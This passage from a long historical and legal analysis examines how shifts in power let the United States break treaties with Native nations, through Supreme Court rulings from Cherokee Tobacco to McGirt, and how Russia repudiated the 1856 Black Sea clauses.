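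The comparison with non-members helps answer the objection that withdrawal merely reflects an earlier change in power or domestic politics. If the withdrawing state had become a less attractive partner for everyone, non-members should have pulled back from it too. But a dispute confined to the treaty's members could still explain both the withdrawal and the cooler relations that followed.

The loss of 7 to 8 per cent may understate what a state stands to lose by withdrawing, because a count of ratifications gives a minor technical agreement the same weight as an arms treaty. It is also an average over many kinds of exit, and the more conspicuous ones lead to larger losses. The figure concerns withdrawal from multilateral treaties, so it cannot be applied directly to the repudiation of a treaty between two rivals. *Previous commitments & future promises* summarises Gibler (2008), which studied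 violations rather than withdrawals and found that leaders who had violated earlier agreements were less likely to form later alliances.

Both findings come from states that left their treaties. Governments that expected heavy losses from leaving presumably stayed, so the losses of those that left probably understate what the others would have lost.

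## How Native nations lost the means to enforce their treaties

When the United States first made treaties with Native nations, it had reason to fear retaliation if it broke them, but a century later it had much less. It ratified about 368 of these treaties between 1778 and 1868, according to *1871* in American Indian magazine. Many of its promises stayed in force on paper after the Native nations had lost the power to enforce them.

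### Why the early United States bargained

American negotiators at first argued that Native nations that had sided with Britain in the Revolutionary War had forfeited their land and could keep part of it only as an act of forgiveness. Several nations rejected the treaties based on this claim, according to the National Park Service's *George Rogers Clark*. In August 1787 Henry Knox, the secretary of war, judged that a war would cost too much and recommended paying for the land, as Britain had done. Congress set aside $20,000 that October.

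In a 1789 report, which the University of Oregon reproduces, Knox estimated that there were 1,500 to 2,000 warriors along the Wabash River, in what is now Indiana, and thought that attacking them would take at least 2,500 men. The United States had fewer than 600 regular soldiers on the frontier. By his estimate, raising and supplying another 1,900 for six months would cost $200,000, ten times the sum set aside for buying land and more than the government could afford. Two years later a Native confederacy destroyed an American army under General Arthur St Clair.

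Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that the government would always do better to send troops against settlers who intruded on Native land than to fight a war on the settlers' behalf. Carlos, Feir and Redish (2022) quote his letter in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* and explain why the government wanted peace. The new government had little money, feared an invasion from Canada, and saw Native nations as possible allies who might otherwise join a European rival. The profitable fur trade also depended on Native hunters.

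From 1790 a federal statute allowed only the United States to buy Native land. The rule gave Native nations some protection from private swindlers, but it left them with a single American buyer.

### How those conditions disappeared

France gave up its claims east of the Mississippi in 1763. The United States bought Louisiana in 1803, which Carlos and colleagues describe as buying the exclusive right to make treaties with the nations living there. Spain ceded Florida in 1819. After the War of 1812, Britain no longer gave Native nations military support against the United States. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains dates the change in the population balance to the same war and describes what followed as "a buyer's market", in which poverty and pressure from settlers left Native nations little choice but to sell land.

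The settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. Carlos and colleagues combined census figures with records of land transfers for 1,855 present-day counties where Native nations first ceded land between 1790 and 1871.

| Decade | Counties with a first cession by the end of the decade | Average settlers per square mile at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1790s | 3% | 0.1 |
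| 1800s | 10% | 0.4 |
| 1810s | 34% | 1.0 |
| 1820s | 50% | 2.2 |
| 1830s | 65% | 3.9 |
| 1840s | 74% | 6.8 |
| 1850s | 76% | 10.2 |
| 1860s | 92% | 15.7 |
| 1870–71 | 100% | 21.2 |

The largest jump came in the 1810s, when these counties averaged about one settler per square mile. Local crowding can hardly explain it, but the loss of British support fits the timing well. Settlers did matter, however, since a county was more likely to change hands if a neighbouring county had more settlers, even after Carlos and colleagues allowed for the number in the county itself. Some of the causation may run the other way, because settlers had reason to gather beside land they expected the government to acquire.

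The military balance shifted later. After the Civil War the United States kept a standing army of 25,000 and stationed a third of it, more than 8,000 soldiers, in the division that covered the Great Plains. Knox had only 600 for the whole frontier. Railways also made the interior easier to reach. The Pacific Railroad Act of 1862 granted the Union Pacific land that still belonged to Native nations and directed the government to end their title "as rapidly as may be".

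These changes also removed the commercial reason for peace. Fur traders had needed Native hunters to stay on their land, but farmers, miners and railway companies wanted the land without them.

### The choice between raiding and trading

The economists Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade*, modelled the choice between fighting for land and negotiating for it. They adapted the theory of legal disputes, as the International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade* explains, with war on the frontier taking the place of a trial. People who sue each other usually settle because a trial is expensive for both, and the settlement reflects what each could expect from a judge.

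Suppose, as in the earlier bargaining model, that a tract is worth 100 to each side, the United States has a 50 percent chance of winning a war for it, and the war would cost each side 30. Each side expects a net gain of 20 from fighting, so the United States will pay up to 80 for the tract and the Native nation will accept anything above 20. If the American chance of winning rises to 90 percent and the American cost falls to 5, the United States expects a net gain of 85 from a war and will pay no more than 15. The Native nation now expects a net loss of 20 from fighting and may accept almost any offer.

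So a shift in power doesn't have to reduce the number of treaties, but it should make them much worse for the weaker side. Wood (1992) tested this in *The elasticity of force* by examining the terms of treaties with Native nations, and concluded that the government had used its military superiority to push down the price of land.

As in the earlier model, war can break out if the two sides disagree about who would win. It is also more likely if the people who want the land do not pay for the fighting. Settlers who had to raise a militia bore much of the cost themselves, while taxpayers elsewhere paid for a standing army. According to a review from the Independent Institute, Anderson later argued that the standing army best explained the rise in wars after the Civil War. But settlers and railways were reaching the Plains in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase the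 army caused.

The model also counts sales made under threat of war as trade. In the example, a sale at 15 is trade even though the seller agreed only because a war would be worse. *Settler Colonialism Coercion and Activism* (2020), a later economic paper, describes American dealings with Native peoples as predominantly coercive, including those that avoided war. The model is consistent with this view, since its prices already depend on what each side could do by force. But a period with many treaties and few battles was not necessarily one of free exchange.

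### Did terms follow power or institutions?

Terms could also have worsened because the House of Representatives gained a say in them. The president and the Senate had handled treaties until 1871, when Congress ended formal treaty-making and so gave the House a role in later agreements. House members answered to local voters, many of whom wanted land.

In *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012), the political scientist Arthur Spirling tested whether this reform mattered. He digitised nearly 600 treaties and later agreements from 1784 to 1911, including some that never took effect, and compared their wording statistically. The main differences fell along a single scale, from mild documents with words such as "peace" and "friendship" to harsh ones with words such as "relinquish" and "reservation".

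In his summary *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (2014), Spirling notes that the terms of the agreements began to get harsher in the 1820s. On average, this trend hardly changed after 1871. He attributes the harsher terms to the growing economic and military strength of the United States, and concludes that institutional rules make little difference to a weaker party when the gap in power is overwhelming.

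The result is stronger evidence against the 1871 explanation than for any particular alternative. By the 1820s Britain had stopped supporting Native nations, but demand for farmland was also rising, and Southern politicians were pressing for the removal of whole nations. The index also measures only the wording of agreements, not what the land was worth or whether the United States kept its side.

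### The Cherokee win in court

The Cherokee held their land in the Southeast under federal treaties. They were settled farmers, and some owned slaves. Georgia wanted the land, especially after prospectors found gold there around 1830, and extended its own laws over Cherokee territory. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which authorised the president to exchange land west of the Mississippi for Native land in the existing states and provided money to do so.

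In 1831 the Supreme Court declined to hear a case brought by the Cherokee because it considered them a "domestic dependent nation" and not a foreign state. The next year, in *Worcester v. Georgia*, the court took up the case of a missionary whom Georgia had imprisoned for living among the Cherokee without a state licence, and ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land.

Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson, who favoured removal, did nothing to enforce the Cherokee's rights. In 1835 federal commissioners signed the Treaty of New Echota with a minority of Cherokee who were willing to leave. The Cherokee government rejected the treaty, but the Senate ratified it. Carlos and colleagues consider it invalid under both Cherokee and American law. In 1838 the Army forced most of the remaining Cherokee west on the Trail of Tears, where thousands died.

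In 1792 Jefferson expected to use troops against intruders on Native land because a war with the Cherokee or their neighbours would have been expensive. By the 1830s the Cherokee had no European ally, American states surrounded them, and they had no means to enforce a court judgment in their favour.

The gap in power produced different results in different places. In Michigan, officials urged Native communities to move west in the same decade, but only 651 of about 8,000 people went. Carlos and colleagues suggest that the land there was less attractive to settlers than Georgia's. If so, the value of the land affected how far the United States would go to take it.

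### The Treaty of Fort Laramie and the Black Hills

Unlike the Cherokee, the Sioux of the northern Plains got their treaty by fighting. In 1866 and 1867 warriors under Red Cloud fought the Army over the Powder River country, where forts protected a road to the Montana settlements. The Treaty of Fort Laramie followed on 29 April 1868. A historian wrote in 1904 that this was the only time the United States had gone to war and then conceded everything its enemy demanded.

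Article II of the *Treaty of Fort Laramie (1868)*, reproduced by the National Archives, set aside a reservation covering about half of present-day South Dakota, including the Black Hills, for the "absolute and undisturbed use" of the Sioux, and the United States agreed to keep unauthorised people out. Article XVI recognised a further area as unceded Indian territory and required the Army to abandon its posts there and close the road to them. Under Article XII, any later cession of reservation land was valid only if at least three-fourths of the adult Sioux men signed it, a requirement that would have ruled out a treaty like New Echota.

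Other terms weakened the Sioux over time. The Sioux agreed to stop opposing the railways being built on the Plains. They could hunt outside the reservation only as long as there were enough buffalo to justify it. The government promised food rations to those who could not feed themselves, but only for four years. As the herds shrank, the Sioux came to depend on food that Congress had no treaty duty to provide after 1872.

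In 1874 Lieutenant Colonel George Custer led an expedition into the Black Hills, found gold, and set off a rush of prospectors. That September General Philip Sheridan ordered his troops to keep prospectors out by force, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Sioux Nation*, which upheld an award to the Sioux in 1980. He also let it be known that he would support settlement if Congress ended the Sioux's treaty rights, and local newspapers printed his instructions.

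In 1875 a government commission offered the Sioux $400,000 a year to lease the Black Hills, or $6 million to buy them. The Sioux leaders knew about the gold and refused to sell for less than $70 million, and the talks failed. A federal claims commission later put the land's 1877 market value at $17.1 million, about three times the government's offer and a quarter of the Sioux price.

On 9 November 1875, Sheridan reported that President Ulysses Grant had decided the Army should stop resisting the miners. His officers were to carry out the order quietly and keep the decision confidential. The treaty was still law, but the government had stopped enforcing its central promise.

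In December 1875 the Commissioner of Indian Affairs ordered Sioux hunters outside the reservation to return by 31 January 1876 or be treated as "hostiles", although the treaty allowed them to hunt there. The Supreme Court later said the severe winter had made compliance impossible. The Army began its campaign soon after the deadline. On 25 June the Sioux and their Cheyenne allies destroyed Custer's detachment at the Little Bighorn, but they could not sustain the war. The Army took the weapons and horses of those who surrendered, leaving them wholly dependent on government food.

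Congress then used rations as leverage. On 15 August 1876 it passed the act later known as "Sell or Starve", according to the ABA Journal's *Aug. 15, 1876*. The act barred further money for rations until the Sioux gave up the Black Hills and their hunting grounds outside the reservation. A new commission arrived in September with a finished text and presented it only to chiefs and leading men. About 10 per cent of the adult men signed, though Article XII required three-fourths.

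Congress enacted the agreement anyway on 28 February 1877. The United States took more than 7 million acres and the hunting rights, added about 900,000 acres of grazing land to the reservation, and promised rations until the Sioux could support themselves. Congress left the rest of the 1868 treaty in force. It struck out an article about moving the Sioux to the Indian Territory, in present-day Oklahoma, on the ground that they had not agreed to it, even though it ignored the consent rule when it took the Black Hills.

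Grant stopped protecting the Black Hills before the war of 1876, when the Sioux could still defeat an Army detachment. Gold had made the land far more valuable in a single year, and as its value rose, the government became more reluctant to confront its own citizens. The Sioux's military defeat came too late to explain Grant's decision, but it does explain why they could not reverse it and why Congress could dictate terms afterwards.

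### Rival explanations

Some judges and politicians blamed settlers whom Washington could not control. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting in the 1980 case, relied on a 1942 judgment that the government had tried and failed to keep prospectors out of the Black Hills. On that view, Congress feared a war between settlers and Sioux and arranged what it thought was a fair exchange, which eventually included $43 million in rations. The majority replied that Congress in 1877 had made no attempt to match the rations to the value of the land.

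In the 1780s, the federal government could not control settlers. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* describes how more kept coming when General Josiah Harmar evicted settlers from treaty land. Lack of control is a weaker explanation for the failure to keep miners off Sioux land in 1875, since the Army fought a major campaign against the Sioux within months of giving up on the miners. Scattered prospectors in mountains may have been hard to police, but President Grant ordered the Army to stop trying. Settlers also had votes, which Native nations lacked. Congress authorised the Army to remove squatters in 1807, but by 1841 it was giving squatters the first right to buy the land they occupied.

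A related explanation for the broken promises is federal weakness. In California in 1851, more than 100 nations signed 18 treaties that would have left them about 8.5 million acres. The Senate rejected the treaties, and the nations lost their land without compensation. Senator John Weller of California told his colleagues that once miners wanted the reservations, the whole Army could not keep the miners out. He was speaking for a state that wanted the land, so his claim is poor evidence of what the Army could do.

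The government's weakness helped Native nations while they were strong, because it forced the government to pay for land. Ablavsky (2014) shows that supporters of the Constitution used the fear of Native attacks to argue for a stronger government and a standing army, and that Georgia ratified partly to get help in its war with the Creek. The government grew strong against Native nations but remained weak against its own settlers and states, as *Worcester* showed. Treaties would not have failed as they did without both conditions.

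Racial ideology is harder to separate from power. Contempt for Native peoples was common throughout the period, so it cannot by itself explain why terms hardened in the 1820s. In 1816 Secretary of War William Crawford condemned squatting on Native land while calling its owners "savage neighbors". Ideology probably did more to reduce the consequences of breaking promises. Few American voters punished a government for cheating people they considered inferior, and no European state treated a broken Native treaty as a reason to distrust the United States.

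Fraud and duress occurred at many signings, including those of 1835 and 1876. Native nations also faced imposed treaties in the 1780s, but they rejected them and obtained a policy of payment. The Cherokee rejected the 1835 treaty just as firmly, but the Army removed them.

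## How United States law let Congress override Native treaties

The Constitution makes treaties, like federal statutes, part of "the supreme Law of the Land". A Native nation that could no longer fight for its treaty might still have hoped to win in an American court, as the Cherokee did in *Worcester v. Georgia*. But that judgment was against a state, and between 1871 and 1903 the Supreme Court decided that a treaty with a Native nation could not bind Congress.

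### The end of treaty-making

On 3 March 1871 Congress added two provisos to the *Indian Appropriations Act of 1871*, which funded the Indian Department. The first ended recognition of any tribe as a power "with whom the United States may contract by treaty". Under the second, nothing in the act was to "invalidate or impair the obligation of any treaty" already ratified.

The two houses of Congress had been quarrelling over money because the House had to pay for treaties without any say in their terms. Justice William Brennan traced the dispute in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Antoine v. Washington* (1975). In March 1867 Congress took away the executive's authority to make Indian treaties, but restored it in July. The House then refused to fund new treaties until the Senate gave way. Francis Walker, a former Commissioner of Indian Affairs, blamed the House's jealousy of the Senate, but also "the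 insolence of conscious strength".

Ely Parker, the Seneca who ran Indian affairs under President Grant, based his case against treaties with the tribes entirely on relative power. In a passage that American Indian magazine reprints, he wrote that a treaty needs two sovereigns, each with "sufficient authority and force to compel a compliance". He thought the tribes no longer had such force and that making treaties with them was a farce. Representative Aaron Sargent of California told the House that treaties might have been suitable when there were great confederated nations on the border, but that "the whole thing is changed". Congress did not ask any Native leader for an opinion.

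The dispute within Congress explains the timing better than Native weakness does, since the Senate had ratified 59 Indian treaties in the 1860s. But treaties with foreign states could also commit the House to spending, and Sargent accepted that those would continue. Congress could settle its dispute by ending treaty-making with Native nations because those nations had no means of objecting.

Federal commissioners kept negotiating with Native nations after 1871, but they called the results "agreements", and both houses had to approve them by statute. Spirling found that the trend toward harsher wording hardly changed in 1871, which suggests that the new form made little difference to the terms. The form could still affect whether Congress kept them. In 1891 the tribes of the Colville reservation, in Washington state, ceded its northern half for $1.5 million and kept the right to hunt and fish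 there. The House wanted to pay $1.25 an acre from land sales instead. Some senators doubted that the tribes owned the reservation, because a president had created it by order. In 1892 Congress opened the land to settlers with an act that mentioned neither the price nor the hunting rights.

Congress did not authorise the payment until 1906, and paid the last instalment in 1911. The chief negotiator, who had since become chief justice of Washington state, was among those who protested the delay. In 1975 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the ratified agreement was federal law, so the state could not apply its hunting rules to Colville members on the ceded land. An agreement could protect a Native nation against a state as effectively as a treaty would have, but it did not stop Congress from taking the land first and paying for it up to twenty years later.

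### A later statute prevails over an earlier treaty

Elias Boudinot and Stand Watie, both Cherokee, manufactured tobacco in the Cherokee Nation. Under the Cherokee treaty of 1866, they owed federal tax only on what they sold outside the Indian Territory. In 1868 Congress extended its taxes on liquor and tobacco to goods produced anywhere "within the exterior boundaries of the United States", and federal officials then seized Boudinot and Watie's tobacco.

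The U.S. Supreme Court decided the case, *The Cherokee Tobacco*, in 1871. Justice Noah Swayne found that the statute and the treaty conflicted, and that the Constitution did not settle which should apply. He used a rule that courts already applied to foreign treaties, under which the later of the two prevails. Treaties with Native nations, he wrote, "have no higher sanctity" than foreign ones. If Congress had done wrong, the Cherokee would have to ask Congress to correct it.

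Only six of the nine justices took part, and two of them dissented. Justice Joseph Bradley accepted that Congress could override a treaty, but he thought it had to name the Indian Territory or otherwise make its intention clear. The general phrase about exterior boundaries could have referred to Alaska, for example, which the United States had recently bought. EBSCO publishes a similar criticism, that the ruling let Congress end treaty rights by implication and left tribes with little recourse except to Congress itself.

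In United States law, a later statute overrides an earlier treaty, whether the treaty is with a foreign state or a Native nation. But a foreign state keeps its rights under international law and whatever means of retaliation it has. The Cherokee had neither, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1831 that they were not a foreign state. Weak foreign countries were not much better off. In 1889 the Court upheld a statute that shut out Chinese labourers despite treaties with China.

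### Kagama and the power drawn from weakness

Congress also needed authority to pass such statutes, because the Constitution gives it only certain listed powers. In 1883 the Supreme Court held that existing law gave federal courts no jurisdiction over one Sioux's killing of another. Two years later Congress passed the Major Crimes Act, which gave federal courts jurisdiction over seven serious crimes by Native people, including murder, even when the victim was also Native and the crime took place on a reservation. Federal prosecutors soon charged two men, Kagama and Mahawaha, under the act with a murder on the Hoopa Valley reservation in California.

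The government's lawyers relied on Congress's power to regulate commerce with the Indian tribes. In *United States v. Kagama* (1886), U.S. Supreme Court Justice Samuel Miller called this "a very strained construction", since the act had nothing to do with commerce, but he upheld the act anyway. He wrote that the tribes were "wards of the nation", dependent on the United States for much of their food and for their political rights. Their "weakness and helplessness" gave the federal government a duty to protect them, "and with it the power". Only the federal government, he wrote, could enforce its laws on all the tribes.

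Miller acknowledged that the tribes were weak largely because of how the federal government had dealt with them. By his reasoning, the government gained legal authority over Native nations as it made them more dependent. This is the plenary power doctrine, under which Congress has full authority over Native affairs with little court review. Schulzke (2025), in *The Court's Blush*, notes that some would say the Court created the power in this case rather than recognised it.

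### Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock

*Kagama* did not involve a treaty, but the Court later applied plenary power to a treaty promise in a case about the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache. These tribes had made peace at Medicine Lodge in 1867, while they could still raid across the southern Plains. Their treaty set aside a reservation in what is now Oklahoma. Article 12 required at least three-fourths of the adult men to sign any cession of land held in common, a safeguard the Sioux also obtained a year later.

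Armed resistance on the southern Plains ended in the mid-1870s, after which the three tribes lived partly by leasing pasture to cattlemen. By early 1893 a federal payment roll listed only 725 men over eighteen. The U.S. Supreme Court described the negotiations over the tribes' land in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903). In October 1892 three federal commissioners proposed that each member take an individual plot, called an allotment, and that the tribes give up the rest. The tribes would receive $2 million for about 2.15 million acres of surplus farming and grazing land, or roughly 93 cents an acre. Tribal members thought the land was worth $2.5 million, and the commissioners promised to report this to Congress, but the agreement would bind the tribes even if Congress refused the extra money.

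In all, 456 men signed. Whether that was enough depended on who counted as an adult.

| Count | Adult men | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Indian agent's certificate, 1892 | 562 | 81% |
| Payment roll of 1893, men of 21 and over | 639 | 71% |
| Payment roll of 1893, men over 18 | 725 | 63% |

Only the Indian agent's count reached three-fourths, and he would have received land under the agreement as one of several named "friends of the Indians". Because the agreement gave land rights to members over eighteen, the lowest share seems the fairest.

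Signers soon complained that the interpreters had misled them, and the later lawsuit alleged that the interpreters had promised $2.50 an acre. In October 1899 a council that reportedly included 571 men asked Congress to reject the agreement. They wanted a new treaty with enough grazing land to live on, because the climate made farming unreliable. The Interior Department forwarded the protest and pointed out that the agreement required half of each allotment to be farmland, although the reservation had only about thirty acres of farmland per person.

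Congress responded by dropping the farmland requirement, setting aside 480,000 acres of common pasture, and removing the gift of land to the agent. It did not ask the tribes to consent to these changes. On 6 June 1900 it enacted the changed agreement as one section of a law whose title mentioned only the Fort Hall reservation in Idaho. The Senate had known since January 1899 that fewer than three-fourths of the men had signed the original agreement, according to the Interior Department's figures.

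Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued a year later to stop the law from taking effect. A trial court dismissed the case within three weeks. While his appeal was pending, the president ordered the land opened to settlers on 6 August 1901, and more than 50,000 eventually moved in. The Supreme Court ruled on 5 January 1903, too late for an order stopping the opening to have much effect.

Justice Edward White, writing for the Court, first argued that if Article 12 bound Congress, Congress could not divide tribal land without the tribes' consent, even in an emergency. But his account of the facts includes no emergency, and Congress had taken almost eight years to act on the agreement.

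White then wrote that earlier judgments calling the Native right to occupy land "sacred" concerned the rights of states and private persons, not the power of Congress. He also wrote that Congress had exercised plenary authority over the tribes "from the beginning" and that the courts could not control it. His phrase "from the beginning" is hard to reconcile with a passage he quoted from *Kagama* on the next page, in which Miller described governing the tribes by statute as "a new departure".

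Under the later-statute rule, White wrote, Congress could abrogate an Indian treaty, though it would presumably do so only when circumstances justified it and the Indians' own interests might require it. He declined to examine the claims of fraud, the missing signatures or the changed terms, because he considered Congress's decision conclusive. He called the law of 1900 "a mere change in the form of investment" of tribal property. He wrote that the Court had to presume Congress had acted in good faith, and that anyone injured should appeal to Congress. Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed only with the result and gave no reasons.

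### Whether the rulings caused the breaches

Most of the breaches came before the Supreme Court upheld Congress's power to override treaties. Congress took the Black Hills in 1877, nine years before *Kagama*. The General Allotment Act of 1887, also known as the Dawes Act, let the president divide most tribal lands into allotments without the consent of the nations that owned them, according to a 1992 opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia reproduced on FindLaw. The Kiowa land had been open to settlers for seventeen months when the Court decided *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock*. According to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (2025), the government had been violating its treaties for decades, and the decision gave it full legal authority to do so.

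A ruling for Lone Wolf might not have returned the land, since the Cherokee won a judgment in 1832 and still lost their land a few years later. But a favourable ruling could have given the three tribes a claim for the full value of what they lost.

The *Lone Wolf* decision probably made later breaches easier. The consent rule had not saved the Kiowa reservation, but the dispute over signatures helped delay the taking for almost eight years, and the tribes ended up with 480,000 acres of pasture that the original agreement had not included. After 1903 Congress had no legal reason to bargain. The three-fourths rule in the 1868 treaty still covered the Rosebud Sioux in South Dakota in 1904, when Congress passed the first of several acts opening their reservation. The Supreme Court noted in a 1977 opinion that Congress knew of *Lone Wolf* when it passed that act.

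Allotment was already under way, so the Court cannot be responsible for all the land lost afterward. By 1934, when Congress ended the policy, Native nations had lost about 90 million acres, roughly two-thirds of what they had held in 1887. A competing explanation for the policy as a whole is that many reformers sincerely thought private farms would help Native families. That explanation fits the Kiowa case badly, because the tribes and the Interior Department had both told Congress that the land would not support the farms. Congress acknowledged this when it dropped the farmland requirement.

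### A price for taking treaty land

The Supreme Court limited Congress's power in stages. In 1912 it held that Oklahoma could not tax allotments that a federal agreement had exempted. The larger change came in 1980 with *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, a case over the Black Hills. Some earlier decisions had followed *Lone Wolf* in treating Congress as a guardian that could manage tribal property as it chose, while others had required the government to pay for land it took. Justice Harry Blackmun explained in the Court's opinion that the lower court had reconciled these decisions with a test from a case about the Fort Berthold reservation. Under that test, Congress acted as a guardian if it made a good-faith effort to give the tribe the full value of its land; otherwise, it had taken the land and owed compensation.

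The justices approved this approach and held that courts could not simply presume good faith, as White had done. Courts had to make "a thorough and impartial examination of the historical record", in the words of the syllabus, the decision's official summary. The rations that Congress gave for the Black Hills failed the test, so the United States owed the Sioux $17.1 million, the land's value in 1877, plus interest.

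Simple interest at 5 per cent a year brought the total to about $105 million. Compound interest at the same rate would have produced roughly $2.6 billion. The Sioux also needed Congress's permission to sue, which it first gave in 1920. In 1978 Congress let the courts rehear the claim, which the Sioux had lost earlier.

The Sioux refused the money because taking it would have meant accepting the loss of the land. The government has kept it in an account that has grown to more than $1 billion. The ruling makes breaking a treaty more expensive, but it lets Congress take the land as long as it pays.

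### The clear-intent test and McGirt

Six years later, in *United States v. Dion* (1986), the Supreme Court addressed how clearly Congress must show its intent to end a treaty right. Federal prosecutors had charged Dwight Dion, a Yankton Sioux, with shooting bald eagles. His defence was the tribe's 1858 treaty, which preserved hunting rights on its reservation. The Court ruled against him unanimously. Justice Thurgood Marshall looked for clear evidence that Congress had considered the conflict between its statute and the treaty right, and had chosen to end the right. He found it in a 1962 amendment that extended the ban on killing bald eagles to golden eagles and let officials issue permits for Indian hunting. He reasoned that Congress would hardly have provided for permits if it thought the treaty right would continue.

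Bradley had argued for a similar rule in his dissent in the tobacco case. The 1868 tax law mentioned neither the Cherokee nor their treaty, so under the *Dion* test the Cherokee would probably have won. Lone Wolf would still have lost, because the law of 1900 dealt expressly with his tribes' reservation and Congress had received their protest. The test guards against accidental or careless abrogation, but a majority in Congress that is determined to override a treaty can still do so.

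Judges can disagree about whether Congress has overridden a treaty. According to *After United States v Dion*, a law review article, the Court prefers an express statement from Congress but does not require one. In 1993 the Court held that Congress had ended a Sioux tribe's right to regulate hunting and fishing by outsiders on land it had taken for a dam. Two dissenting justices found no evidence that Congress had even considered the matter, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1993).

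The Supreme Court applied its demand for clear words most broadly in *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020). An Oklahoma court had convicted Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole citizen, of sexual crimes against a child on land within the old Creek reservation. He argued that only a federal court could try him under the Major Crimes Act, which the Court had upheld in *Kagama*. The Court agreed, five to four. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Congress had broken up the Creek lands and restricted the Creek government, but had never passed a law ending the reservation promised by treaty. Oklahoma had acted for more than a century as if the reservation were gone, but the Court held that this could not take the place of such a law.

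Oklahoma's courts later applied the same reasoning to other nations, so most of eastern Oklahoma is again reservation land under criminal law. Private owners kept their property. Gorsuch accepted that Congress could still end the reservation if it said so.

In 2022, after Justice Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a new five-vote majority allowed Oklahoma to prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native people on reservations. The following year, five justices held that the Navajo treaty of 1868 did not require the United States to take active steps to secure water for the reservation. Both cases suggest that the protection of treaty rights depends heavily on who sits on the Court.

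### Plenary power today

In *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), the Court upheld a federal law that favours Native families when courts place Native children for adoption. It accepted that Congress has broad power over Native affairs but said this power must come from the Constitution, "not the atmosphere". Quentin Veneno later asked the justices to reconsider *Kagama*, but on 10 November 2025 they declined to hear his case, which left the older ruling in force without endorsing it.

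Gorsuch (2025), joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, dissented from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear *Veneno v. United States*. He called Congress's plenary power over tribes "a theory that should make this Court blush" and argued that it rested on colonial prejudice and had no basis in the Constitution. Without it, he wrote, tribes could deal with serious crimes among their own members. If a tribe and the government both wanted federal help, they could agree on it by treaty.

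The two dissenters, Thomas and Gorsuch, have different aims. The law blog Turtle Talk points out that Thomas has attacked both Congress's powers over Native affairs and tribal sovereignty, whereas Gorsuch finds ample but not unlimited authority for Congress in the Constitution. Congress has also used its broad power to protect Native nations, as in the adoption law. If the Court narrowed that power on Thomas's grounds, tribes could lose such laws without gaining the self-government that Gorsuch describes. But SCOTUSblog's *Conservative justices question the foundation of U.S. colonial rule* warns that under the present doctrine Congress could dissolve a tribe by statute.

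A return to treaties would also have to overcome the 1871 ban on new ones, which is still in force as section 71 of Title 25 of the U.S. Code, *Future treaties with Indian tribes*. Some lawyers doubt that the ban is valid. Senators objected in 1871 that a statute could not take away the president's power to make treaties, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question.

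## Russia and Germany repudiate disarmament terms while the enforcing powers are divided

Once Britain stopped supporting Native nations, no outside power could hold the United States to its treaties with them. By contrast, the coalitions of great powers that defeated Russia and Germany expected to enforce the treaties of 1856 and 1919 together. Russia renounced its disarmament terms after fourteen years and Germany after sixteen, although neither had become stronger than the coalition that defeated it.

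### Russia and the Black Sea

The Treaty of Paris ended the Crimean War on 30 March 1856. Article XI, reprinted in The Times' *Russia and the Treaties of 1856*, opened the Black Sea to merchant ships of every nation and closed it to warships "in perpetuity". Russia and the Ottoman Empire could each keep ten light vessels there but no naval arsenals on the coast. The Ottomans, however, could keep a full fleet just outside the Black Sea, in the Straits and the Aegean. In April, Britain, France and Austria signed another treaty that made any breach of the Paris terms a cause for war.

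Russia was isolated and economically backward, so it had to rely on diplomacy to remove the Black Sea clauses, according to the Presidential Library's *Russia initiated the repeal of the Black Sea neutralization*. Its chance came when Prussia broke up the coalition by defeating Austria in 1866 and invading France in 1870. Distefano's *Le Protocole de Londres du 17 janvier 1871* (2004) describes how Russia's friendly neutrality let Prussia move troops from its eastern border to the French front and discouraged Austria from helping France. A large French army surrendered at Metz on 27 October. Four days later the Russian foreign minister, Alexander Gorchakov, sent the signatories a circular stating that the tsar no longer considered himself bound by the limits on his rights in the Black Sea.

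Gorchakov argued that other states had already broken the settlement. Moldavia and Wallachia had united, contrary to the treaty, and only Russia had objected. Foreign warships had passed through the Straits. Ironclad ships, which nobody had foreseen in 1856, had worsened Russia's disadvantage. In the English version printed in The Times' *The Treaty of 1856*, he complained that the Russian coast lay open even to less powerful states. He referred to changes in the European balance of power but not to the defeat of France. The newspapers were blunter, and one article, *The Treaty of Paris*, described Russia as exploiting the "prostrate condition of France".

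The British foreign secretary, Lord Granville, replied on 10 November. He objected that Russia had made itself the only judge of its grievances, though he did not call them baseless. If any signatory could do this, he argued, every treaty would last only as long as each party pleased. A British envoy told the Prussian chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, that Britain would fight for the sanctity of treaties with or without allies, but the historian A. J. P. Taylor considered this an exaggeration. France could not fight, and Austria feared both Prussia and Russia.

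Bismarck proposed a conference, which opened in London on 17 January 1871. The delegates first declared it an essential principle of the law of nations that no power can release itself from a treaty, or change its terms, without the consent of the other parties. They then considered Russia's request and, on 13 March, signed a treaty abolishing the Black Sea clauses. In return, the Ottomans gained the right to open the Straits in peacetime to the warships of friendly powers if they needed help to uphold the rest of the Paris settlement. The French delegate arrived only for the last session, where he said that he personally saw no sufficient reason for the change.

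Distefano regards the declaration as a real concession, because Russia had to ask for what it had claimed to take. The English jurist W. E. Hall also defended it, but admitted that it may have been weakened because Russia was "given what she had affected to take". Russia had little choice about the procedure if it wanted the other powers to recognise its rights. Bismarck had advised Russia simply to build ships and wait for protests, but Gorchakov refused. When Russia next went to war with the Ottomans, later in the 1870s, it had barely more warships on the Black Sea than in 1871.

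Russia's forces had not grown much before the circular. Russia argued that circumstances had changed, citing ironclads and the principalities, but Distefano suggests that the fundamental change was the weakening of a power that had guaranteed the treaty.

### What Germany accepted

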